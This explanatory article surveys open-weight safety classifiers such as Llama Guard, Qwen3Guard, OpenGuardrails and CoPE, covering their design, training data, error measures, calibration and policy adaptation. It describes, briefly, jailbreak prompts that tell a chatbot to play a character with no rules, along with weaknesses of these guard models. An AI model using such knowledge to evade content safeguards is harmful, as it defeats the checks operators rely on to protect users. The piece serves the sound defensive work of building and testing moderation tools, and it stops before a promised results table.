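# Open-weight safety classifiers for harmful text and audio: how they are built, tested and evaded

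## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that checks whether a piece of content, such as a chat message, a forum post or a stretch of speech, breaks a content policy, which is a written statement of what a service forbids and what it exempts. Engineers also call these models guard models or guardrails. Social networks and games run them on what people say to each other, and companies that operate chatbots run them on users' requests and the chatbot's replies. Some classifiers are available only as a hosted service, where customers send in content and get back a verdict. Others have open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware.

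The earliest automated filters matched text against lists of forbidden words. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter blocked residents of the English town of Scunthorpe because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, 2026). The next classifiers learned from human-labelled comments. One of them was Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Since 2023, when Meta published Llama Guard, most new classifiers have been language models that developers adapt to judge content.

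### Before the model, after it, or between people

A safety classifier can check a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, which estimates $p(Y \mid X)$, from response classification, which estimates $p(Y \mid X, R)$, where $X$ is the prompt, $R$ is the response and $Y$ is the classifier's verdict. Prompt classification can stop a request before the chatbot writes anything. Response classification happens later, but it can still catch harmful output after a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around a model's safety training) has succeeded.

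The response check also takes the prompt as input, since a reply such as "about two tablets" means little on its own. However, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a classifier can rely on features of the prompt when it should be judging the response. It may then wrongly flag a polite refusal of a dangerous request.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) caution in *CoPE* that classifiers built to guard chatbots may not suit moderating posts and messages between people. Large platforms sort content by the classifier's score, act automatically on some of it and send harder cases to human reviewers. *CoPE* estimates that a model that needs more than 100 milliseconds cannot filter in real time, so a platform must either let a post circulate before checking it or make users wait.

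Operators often run several classifiers in sequence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company first checks for biology and self-harm content with small, fast models tuned to miss very little, then passes only what they flag to a slower model. Two services that use the same classifier can therefore behave quite differently. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) asks operators to state whether they filter prompts, responses or both, which harm categories they switch on, the score at which they block content, and what happens to the content they reject.

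### Why platforms want the weights

Cost is the most obvious reason. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the price of a large commercial model at cents per call, which is too expensive for a platform that makes billions of decisions a day. Ponak, writing for ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools, says in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that cost often determines whether a filter runs on every call or only on a sample. A 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, fits on one consumer graphics card.

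Running the model itself also helps an operator protect privacy, because it does not have to send its users' messages to another company. It can train the model further on its own examples, where the licence allows, and keep the version it has tested. A hosted service can close or change while customers depend on it. Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, with no direct help for customers who must move, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. When Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud and bullying in text, its maker was issuing new releases almost daily, so every result had to carry a release number.

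Open weights also let outsiders inspect a classifier by running any test they like, as often as they like, and this includes people who want to evade it. A classifier can be open-weight even if its training data is not released. In a comparison by Chakrabarti and colleagues, WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, comes with both weights and data, while Google's ShieldGemma comes with weights alone.

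### Two designs

One design is an encoder with a classification head. The encoder reads the whole text at once, every word in the light of every other, and condenses it into a list of numbers, the vector $h$. The head is a small matrix $W$ that turns $h$ into one score per label, and the highest score wins:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max (W h)$$

LeanGuard, which Na (2026) presents in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, works this way. It has 395 million parameters and one encoder with three heads. In a single pass, the heads predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies or refuses, and whether the reply is harmful.

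The other design keeps a language model as it is and has it answer in words. The input contains an instruction and the content, and the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is the verdict, for example "safe" or "unsafe". Many such models then write the name of the harm category. A language model assigns a raw score $z$, called a logit, to every token it might write next, so Liu and colleagues obtain a probability by comparing the two label tokens and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary:

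$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

A plain-language instruction can include descriptions of the harm categories, or even a policy supplied with each request. The larger models' main advantage seems to be this flexibility, more than accuracy. Na trained both designs on the same 127,465 conversations and scored them on public test sets. The encoder, LeanGuard, averaged 82.9 on F1, a measure of accuracy defined below, against 81.4 for a language model three times its size that wrote only the label. A model of that larger size that first wrote out its reasoning reached 82.1. Na does not take this as proof that encoders are better, because the encoder had newer pretraining, and suggests that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. Encoders can also offer some of this flexibility. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that takes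 label names and descriptions as part of its input and is competitive with language-model guards 23 to 90 times larger.

### Training and where the examples come from

Developers of either design usually start with a model that has already learned general language from a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples. They measure how little probability the model gave to each correct label and adjust its parameters to reduce that error. For a large model they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so that the adapted matrix is $W_0 + BA$. Together, $A$ and $B$ hold far fewer numbers than $W_0$. In the traditional method, the classifier is not given the policy itself. As OpenAI explains, it has to infer the rule from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common.

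The classifier then depends on its examples, and a model can supply them in two ways that are easy to confuse. Synthetic data are texts that a model has written or rewritten, usually to order, such as a threat in the style of a game chat or a harmless message on the same subject. Machine labels are verdicts that a model assigns to content, which may be real. If a model labels real posts, the language is authentic but the labels include the model's mistakes. With synthetic data, the developer knows the intended label, but the text may not match the request or resemble what people write.

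Tuzhykov ran into both problems with synthetic data while building a test set of 2,332 invented messages. In one step, Tuzhykov asked models to remove every harmful element from a harmful message while keeping most of the words. A separate model judged 38 of 71 rewrites by Google's Gemini to be still harmful, so Tuzhykov regenerated them. On the finished set, Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Anthropic's Claude, 89.5% of Gemini's, and 67.9% of those by Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen figure is rough because Qwen wrote only a small control group, with 28 harmful messages. Still, a gap that large suggests that a classifier's score on synthetic text depends partly on which model wrote the text.

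### Precision, recall and the rest

Each item a classifier judges falls into one of four groups, depending on its correct label and the classifier's verdict: true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), false positives (FP, harmless but flagged), false negatives (FN, harmful but not flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless and not flagged). The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

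Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, used because it stays close to the lower of the two. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a model with 72.3% precision and 6.1% recall on a hate-speech test. The ordinary average of these figures is 39%, but the model's F1 is 11%. For several classes, *Case as Judge* (2026) averages the F1 scores with equal weight and also reports the recall of the worst class, which a good average can hide.

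Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which content counts as a violation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful content. Precision and recall therefore depend on the threshold, and a fair comparison sets each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate, say 1%, and then compares recall. A badly chosen threshold can cause errors even when the scores separate harmful from harmless content well. On English messages about gambling, Tuteliq Detect's risk score separated the two perfectly, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages.

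A score is more useful if it means what it appears to mean. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

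$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Liu and colleagues measured nine open guard models and found them overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence was far off, with an ECE of 34.9%. Newer models do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" each account for the whole text.

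This matters when an operator wants the classifier to act alone if it is confident and refer other cases to a person, a policy that *UniGuard* (2026) tests. It also matters for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning first and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. This left almost no intermediate scores to use as thresholds, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate had to stay at 1%.

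### When harm is rare

Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 messages, 5,000 (0.5%) of which are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 4,500 of the harmful messages and 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Only 31% of the 14,450 flagged messages are harmful, so there are more than two false alarms for every real violation.

Nothing is wrong with the classifier; harmless messages are just so numerous that 1% of them outweighs 90% of the harm. If $p$ is the prevalence, the share of all content that is harmful, then, in the form given by *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026),

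$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{recall}}{p \times \text{recall} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

Recall and the false positive rate do not contain $p$. Precision does, and so does F1. Many benchmarks are roughly half harmful and half harmless, which sets $p$ near 50% and makes the same classifier look like a different one:

| | Balanced benchmark | Platform traffic |
|---|---|---|
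| Harmful messages | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless messages | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 50 | 9,950 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 31.1% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 46.3% |

Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that passed every message on this platform would be 99.5% accurate. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) calls accuracy generally unhelpful on its own.

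The assumed 0.5% may be too high. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21%, and of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08%. At 0.2%, the classifier above would have a precision of 15%. Tuzhykov's results for a real product show the same drop. F1 was between 0.92 and 0.96 on balanced English sets, but if 1% of traffic were harmful, precision could be as low as 8% to 20%, depending on the category. These precision figures are pessimistic bounds. In half the categories the service raised no false alarms, but each had little more than a hundred harmless English messages, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%.

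Platforms can do better than 31%. Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook is correct, though this figure covers the company's enforcement as a whole, not any single classifier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That sounds far better than one mistake in eleven, but the two figures are compatible because the first is a share of enforcement and the second is a share of all content.

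Reaching 90% precision in the worked example without losing recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05%. Adding a second classifier is often easier. Harm is no longer rare among the 14,450 flagged messages, so running a second model with the same error rates on them would leave 4,050 correct flags and about 100 false alarms, though recall would fall to 81%. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they will often misclassify the same messages, so the gain is smaller.

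Recall is also harder to check than precision once a classifier is running. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that an auditor can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of flagged items, but estimating recall requires searching through everything the classifier let pass. In the example, the classifier let 985,550 messages pass, 500 of which were harmful, so an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would expect to find about five harmful ones.

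## How Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard apply categories fixed in training

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for most later open-weight classifiers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to read a list of harm categories and a conversation, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. After "unsafe", the model lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line, such as O3 for the third category.

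Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on three quarters of a small set of 13,997 prompt-and-reply pairs. They took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and an internal Llama model wrote the replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who specialise in provoking bad behaviour from models, labelled both the prompts and the replies. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

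### What editing Llama Guard's list changes

Llama Guard's list of harm categories is part of its input, so an operator can edit it. To prepare the model for such edits, Inan and colleagues varied the list during training. In some examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not memorise which code meant which harm.

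The Llama Guard paper then tested the edited category lists on OpenAI Moderation, a set of 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original list, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856.

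Replacing the category list raised the score by only 0.010. Most of the score came from what the model had already learned, since the two lists overlap and the test measured only whether the model could recognise harmful text, whatever the category. Scores fell when the model also had to pick the right OpenAI category. Llama Guard had learned violence and hate as one category, while OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. Further training changed the model's behaviour more reliably. After training on a fifth of the training data from ToxicChat, another public test set, Llama Guard matched a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

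Later versions changed the categories and the base model. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* adopted a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added a check for attempts to abuse code-running tools. Meta used synthetic data for this check, including harmless examples chosen to be close to the boundary with harmful ones. The model covered eight languages.

Llama Guard 4, the newest version, dates from April 2025. It has 12 billion parameters and 14 categories, and it accepts images as well as text. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on an in-house English test of chatbot replies. Recall was four points higher than version 3's, and the false positive rate was three points lower. In seven other languages, recall was only 43%, slightly below version 3's. If 0.5% of content were harmful, only about 3% of flags would be correct at the English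 rates, although the harmless examples in such a test are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Meta published no comparison with rival classifiers because most of them follow different policies.

### How Qwen3Guard got its training data

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It supports 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen3Guard-Gen variant reads a complete prompt or response and writes its verdict in words, while Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a response as the chatbot produces it. Both use eight harm categories, including violence, personal information, political misinformation and copyright, plus a ninth for jailbreaks that applies only to prompts.

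Qwen3Guard-Gen also receives its category list as part of the input, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says the model has no mechanism for adapting to a different policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares seven open models on a 14-category policy. It gives that policy to six of them but runs Qwen3Guard on its built-in categories as a reference point.

Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as Llama Guard's, and mixes human-labelled and synthetic data. Qwen divided its policy into narrow topics, collected a few sample prompts for each and asked language models to write more. Some instructions included a keyword, such as "TNT" for explosives, to vary the wording. Others asked for pairs with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat "how to make" as a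 sign of danger.

Harmful responses were harder to obtain because chatbots with safety training seldom write them, so Qwen used a base model that had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Qwen also collected the reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write before they answer, since an operator may want to check that text too.

Several Qwen models voted on labels for the examples that had none. Their safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels. The Qwen team then translated the data into 15 more languages and checked the translations with software, a language model and human spot checks. Chinese and English still make up almost half of the data, so for most of the 119 languages the classifier depends on what its base model learned in general pretraining.

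### The third label

Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the operator's policy. Few examples of this kind existed, so Qwen derived the label from disagreements between models.

The method exploits a side effect of training. A classifier that sees more safe examples becomes more permissive and starts to pass borderline texts that it would otherwise flag. Qwen split its data into halves, A and B, and used different proportions of safe and unsafe examples from A to train a strict model and a loose one. Both models then judged B. Where they agreed, the text received their shared verdict, and where they disagreed, it became "controversial". Qwen repeated the process with the halves exchanged, so that no model labelled its own training data. (The technical report contradicts itself on one detail: it attributes the strict model to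 extra safe examples, although its own preliminary experiment found that these make a model more permissive.)

Finally, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model helped to correct labelling errors, which raised average F1 by between about half a point and one point.

Qwen3Guard counts "controversial" texts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The label marks texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe that Qwen's models had learned. People may well disagree about many of these texts, but the labeling did not involve people with different policies judging the same text.

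### Judging a response token by token

A chatbot usually shows its reply while it is still writing, so a classifier that waits for the end may act after the user has read something harmful. An operator could run Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly during the reply, but unless the software saved its earlier work, each run would process the reply again from the start. Checking a 1,024-token reply every 32 tokens would then mean processing 16,896 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once. Small classification heads on the last layer of its language model produce a safety label and a harm category after every new token.

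To train those heads, Qwen needed to know where in each harmful response the harm began. It cut the response after token $i$ and had several language models continue it in $k$ different ways. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged each completed version $C_{i,j}$, and token $i$ became a candidate if at least 85% of the versions were unsafe or controversial:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\bigl[C_{i,j}\ \text{is unsafe or controversial}\bigr] \geq 0.85$$

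This test alone can place the harm too early. After a request for bomb instructions, the words "Here are the steps" are harmless, but most continuations would be harmful. A larger Qwen model therefore classified the text up to token $i$ without considering possible continuations. The first token to fail both tests marked the start of the harm, and every token from there on received the response's label. In use, the classifier raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so a single one doesn't stop a reply.

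Qwen reports that its streaming model scores about two points of F1 lower on average than the model that writes out its verdicts. At 8 billion parameters, the average fell from 90.0 to 88.3 on English prompts and from 83.9 to 81.1 on English responses. The smallest model lost far more on one multilingual set of prompts, dropping from 74.8 to 64.4. The losses on prompts must come from the change from written verdicts to classification heads, or from the different training, because both models read the whole prompt before judging it.

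Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the model's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. The model detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of responses that included the chatbot's reasoning. Qwen also connected the 4-billion-parameter version to a small chatbot that could delete its latest words and try again. The share of safe replies, as judged by a larger Qwen model, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

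### Scores that depend on the mode

Qwen compared the F1 scores of Qwen3Guard-Gen and seven other open classifiers. It used seven public test sets of English prompts and seven of English responses, along with translated, multilingual and in-house sets. On English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen averaged 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard at 87.0, WildGuard at 85.8 and Llama Guard 4 at 75.9.

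However, that 90.0 uses the better-scoring mode for each test set. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels, and in a single fixed mode the model averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. On English responses, it leads in either mode, averaging 83.6 in strict and 82.4 in loose, compared with 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard.

Which mode scores better also varies between tests and is hard to predict. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode. But in a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, and loose mode scored higher in Arabic too.

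### Why one boundary cannot suit every benchmark

Three of the English prompt sets show the problem most clearly. The F1 scores below are from Qwen's comparison.

| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 |
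| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 |

Aegis, a test set from Nvidia, labels many borderline prompts as harmful, while ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation label fewer of them that way. WildGuard agrees well with Aegis's labels but flags too many prompts on OpenAI Moderation. Qwen3Guard can do well on all three only if the user switches modes. A 4-billion-parameter version that Qwen trained without the third label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1 on Aegis. An early version of the same size with the label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat and 80.2 on OpenAI Moderation in loose mode, and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode.

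The benchmarks' labels differ more for prompts than for responses. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark designers allow a doubtful prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to block it before it reaches the chatbot.

Part of the gap between the columns arises because F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are in each set. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) lists 362 harmful prompts among 2,853 in ToxicChat's test data, but 233 among 359 in Aegis. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on both sets would have an F1 of about 70 on ToxicChat and 92 on Aegis, even if their labelling rules were identical. Those F1 scores are close to Qwen3Guard's in strict mode, so its low score on ToxicChat is weaker evidence of a policy conflict than it appears.

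The written labelling rules do conflict, though. A prompt might contain no insult, threat or sexual content but tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules and answer every later question, including those its makers forbid. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels what people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. It counts harmless-looking text as toxic if the text is meant to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, so this prompt is harmful under its rule. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the categories behind OpenAI Moderation: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The prompt fits none of them, so it is safe under those rules.

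Choosing strict or loose mode cannot resolve this conflict. Qwen3Guard scores better in loose mode on both ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, yet the two sets require opposite verdicts on this prompt. They differ in the kinds of content they prohibit as well as in how severe the content must be. A request for shoplifting advice raises the same problem, because Llama Guard's criminal planning category covers it and OpenAI's list does not.

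### OpenGuardrails and the adjustable threshold

One month after Qwen3Guard's release, *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) proposed replacing the third label with two controls that an operator can set for each request. The first is which harm categories to check, so a creative-writing service could switch off the check for political content. The second is a threshold on the probability of "unsafe", which the software reads from the model's first token.

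Wang and Li suggest thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A message with a probability of 0.4 would be flagged at 0.3 but would pass at 0.5 and 0.7. Qwen3Guard's users, by contrast, have only two settings for everything labelled controversial.

Llama Guard already had a form of both controls, with an editable category list and a score from its first token. Qwen3Guard's verdict is a word with a probability, so a threshold can be applied to it, and Lek and colleagues measured the model's calibration, which requires a confidence score. Wang and Li nevertheless argue that Qwen3Guard cannot support a threshold because it writes its verdict as structured text. Qwen produced the third label by comparing models, although Wang and Li describe it as dependent on human validation.

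The OpenGuardrails model has 14 billion parameters. Wang and Li compressed it by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which reduced its memory use by a factor of 4.2. They describe the compressed model as having 3.3 billion parameters, but this method does not remove any, so that figure is best read as a measure of memory.

On six English prompt sets the model averaged 87.1, compared with 84.3 for the largest Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Its scores also varied less across the three disputed sets, with 79.1 on ToxicChat, 86.6 on OpenAI Moderation and 82.0 on Aegis. But Wang and Li give only one score per test set, so the results do not show how much an operator gains by moving the threshold.

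Their multilingual results need more caution. OpenGuardrails averaged 97.3 on RTP-LX and 97.2 on a set of multilingual responses, while the best Qwen3Guard scores were 85.0 and 78.1. Wang and Li do not describe the training data, so the model may have learned from examples labelled in the same way as the tests. Their comparison also gives Qwen3Guard's largest model 88.1 for Arabic prompts in loose mode, while Qwen's own report gives it 43.5.

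Later work suggests that a threshold solves only part of the problem. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested existing classifiers at several levels of strictness and found that their performance dropped substantially when the level changed, even when each level had its own threshold. Its own classifier gives a risk score from 0 to 100, and its training is meant to make that score reflect severity. A classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe is less likely to rank a mild violation below a serious one. Overconfidence is also common among open guard models, and it makes moving the threshold even less useful.

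Changing the threshold also can't exempt one kind of text within a category. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general explanations about wellness but refuse anything that amounts to a diagnosis. Llama Guard 4 puts medical advice in the same category as financial and legal advice. Removing that category from the list may let diagnoses pass too. If the company instead keeps the category and raises the threshold, the texts that pass will be those the model flags with the least confidence, and some may be diagnoses.

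## How CoPE learns from policies that contradict each other

The healthcare company that wants to allow wellness advice but refuse diagnoses needs a classifier that can read and apply that rule, including the exemption. A policy-adaptive classifier receives the policy as ordinary text with each piece of content, so the operator can change its behaviour by editing the text. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* describes a policy that flags requests to edit an existing photo but passes requests for a new image of a fictional character. A fixed-category classifier would need new training examples to learn that distinction.

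However, a model that receives a policy does not necessarily follow it. Suppose a developer labels 50,000 posts under one hate-speech policy and puts that policy at the top of every training example. Because the policy text never changes, it doesn't help the model predict the labels. The model can do just as well by memorising which sorts of post count as violations, and if an operator later edits the policy, the verdicts may stay the same. Adding a second policy on a different subject, such as drug sales, doesn't solve the problem, because the model can use the policy to identify the subject and then apply the standard it memorised for it. Llama Guard's training with edited lists went a little further, but it taught the model only to check whether a category was on the list, not to read its definition.

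Chakrabarti and colleagues compared CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, with eleven other systems. Only three of those were designed to take a policy as input: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and STAND-Guard. General-purpose chatbots also accept policies, but they have built-in standards for what is offensive, and earlier research found that small changes in a prompt's phrasing could change their answers. CoPE is a family of small models from Zentropi, the San Francisco company where Chakrabarti and Willner work, and its training is designed to make memorising one standard useless.

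### The same post with opposite labels

The method, Contradictory Example Training, labels the same content under policies that disagree. Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and the correct label under that policy, so the same content has opposite labels in different examples.

A classifier could judge the sentence "Old people are hopeless with computers" under a broad, a medium and a narrow hate-speech policy, and under a version of the medium policy with one word removed.

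| Policy | What it forbids | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Any negative generalisation about a group of people, jokes included | 1 (violation) |
| Medium | Claims that a group defined by race, religion, sex or age is less capable than others | 1 (violation) |
| Medium, without "age" | The same claims about groups defined by race, religion or sex | 0 (no violation) |
| Narrow | Threats of violence against a racial or religious group | 0 (no violation) |

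A model that ignored the policies would have to give the same answer four times, so it would be right only twice. More generally, if a share $q$ of the policies forbid a post, a model that looks only at the post can reach an accuracy of at most

$$\max(q,\ 1-q)$$

A model that reads the policy can be right every time, as long as each policy has one correct answer for each post. Training favours using the policy because that reduces the error on these examples.

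The model can't learn to apply a policy from posts that every policy forbids or every policy allows, because $q$ is then 1 or 0 and it can label them correctly without reading the policy. The method therefore needs plenty of content that some policies forbid and others allow. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose harm areas where they could find posts ranging from mild to severe. The policies had to be clear and different from one another, but they didn't have to be sensible.

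CoPE's developers argue that a model trained on very permissive and very strict policies can also apply any policy in between. This is plausible where the policies differ in ways the model has already seen, such as which groups they protect. It is less certain for a policy that covers a new subject or draws a new kind of distinction.

### Binocular Labeling

The method fails if the policies are vague. Under a rule that only prohibits offensive content about protected groups, a model can rely on a general sense of what is offensive and still match most of the labels. The CoPE team therefore wrote policies that a reader can answer yes or no from the text alone, without checking whether a claim is true or guessing what its author intended. The template in *CoPE-A*, the first model's documentation, has an overview, definitions of terms, guidance on ambiguous language and lists of what the label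 includes and excludes.

The team developed a procedure called Binocular Labeling to find ambiguities that even a careful policy author can miss. It compares the labels that two wordings of the same policy produce.

1. A person drafts the policy. This is the main version.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites the policy in words that are as different as possible but have the same meaning. A person lightly corrects the result, which becomes the alternative version.
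3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels a collection of posts under the alternative version.
4. SafetyKit labels the same posts again under the main version.
5. The team sets aside every post that received the same label twice. For each of the others, a person decides which label is more faithful to the main version.
6. The team revises the main version, using these disagreements and the explanations that SafetyKit writes for its labels, and returns to step 2.

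The process stops when the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. F1 usually compares a classifier's verdicts with correct labels, but here it measures agreement. If $a$ is the number of posts flagged under both wordings, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers flagged under only one, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

Suppose SafetyKit labels 1,000 posts and flags 180 under both versions, 20 under the main version only and 15 under the alternative only. The F1 is 360/395, or 0.91, and the team has to read only the 35 posts on which the versions disagree.

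Those posts also help show what is wrong with the draft. If the main version forbids "attacks" on a group and the alternative says "hostile remarks", SafetyKit might flag the sentence about old people under one and pass it under the other. The author can then define "attack" in the next draft so that it is clear whether the sentence is forbidden.

The main weakness is that SafetyKit can misread both versions in the same way, so the labels match and nobody reviews the post. A vague policy could also pass the test, because GPT-4 may apply its own consistent standard of what is offensive under either wording. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a usable policy as one on which human readers agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, but the procedure measures how well a GPT-4 tool agrees with itself. A last round of human correction also concentrated on disagreements, so it was unlikely to catch SafetyKit's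 consistent errors.

### Up to 25 versions of one policy

For each harm area, the team started with a "seed policy" of moderate strictness. Moderate policies tend to have many inclusions and exceptions to change. The team wrote four variants of each seed, from very permissive to very strict, by widening or narrowing what the policy forbade and what it exempted. Each variant went through Binocular Labeling, and the team kept the reworded version at the end so that the five policies would differ in phrasing as well as strictness.

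In some harm areas, the team then made three to five smaller variants of each of the five policies, giving 15 to 25 policies per seed. For each variant, they removed a subcategory or definition and left the rest of the wording unchanged, much as "age" is removed in the table above. SafetyKit relabelled the same posts under each new variant, and people reviewed the labels that changed.

A model trained only on the five main policies could learn another shortcut, flagging more posts under any policy that sounds strict, regardless of exactly what it forbids. The small variants help prevent this because two policies that differ by one protected group sound equally strict, so the model has to use the list of groups to tell them apart.

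The final training set had about 60,000 labels on posts from public internet forums. The number of different posts must be much lower, since a post that SafetyKit labels under 20 policies counts 20 times. The team fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on this data with LoRA. The resulting model, CoPE-A-9B, came out in December 2024, a year before the paper. It takes a policy and a post as input and outputs a single token, 1 or 0. This takes less than 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, so it may exceed the team's own 100-millisecond limit for real-time filtering.

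### How CoPE-A-9B performed

Most public test sets can't measure this ability well because their makers don't publish the rules they gave to human labellers. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead tested on some posts and policy variants that they had held back from training. They tested seven harm areas but published scores for five, leaving out violent threats and drug sales. Their one external test was Ethos, a public hate-speech set with known labelling guidelines. The table shows F1 in per cent.

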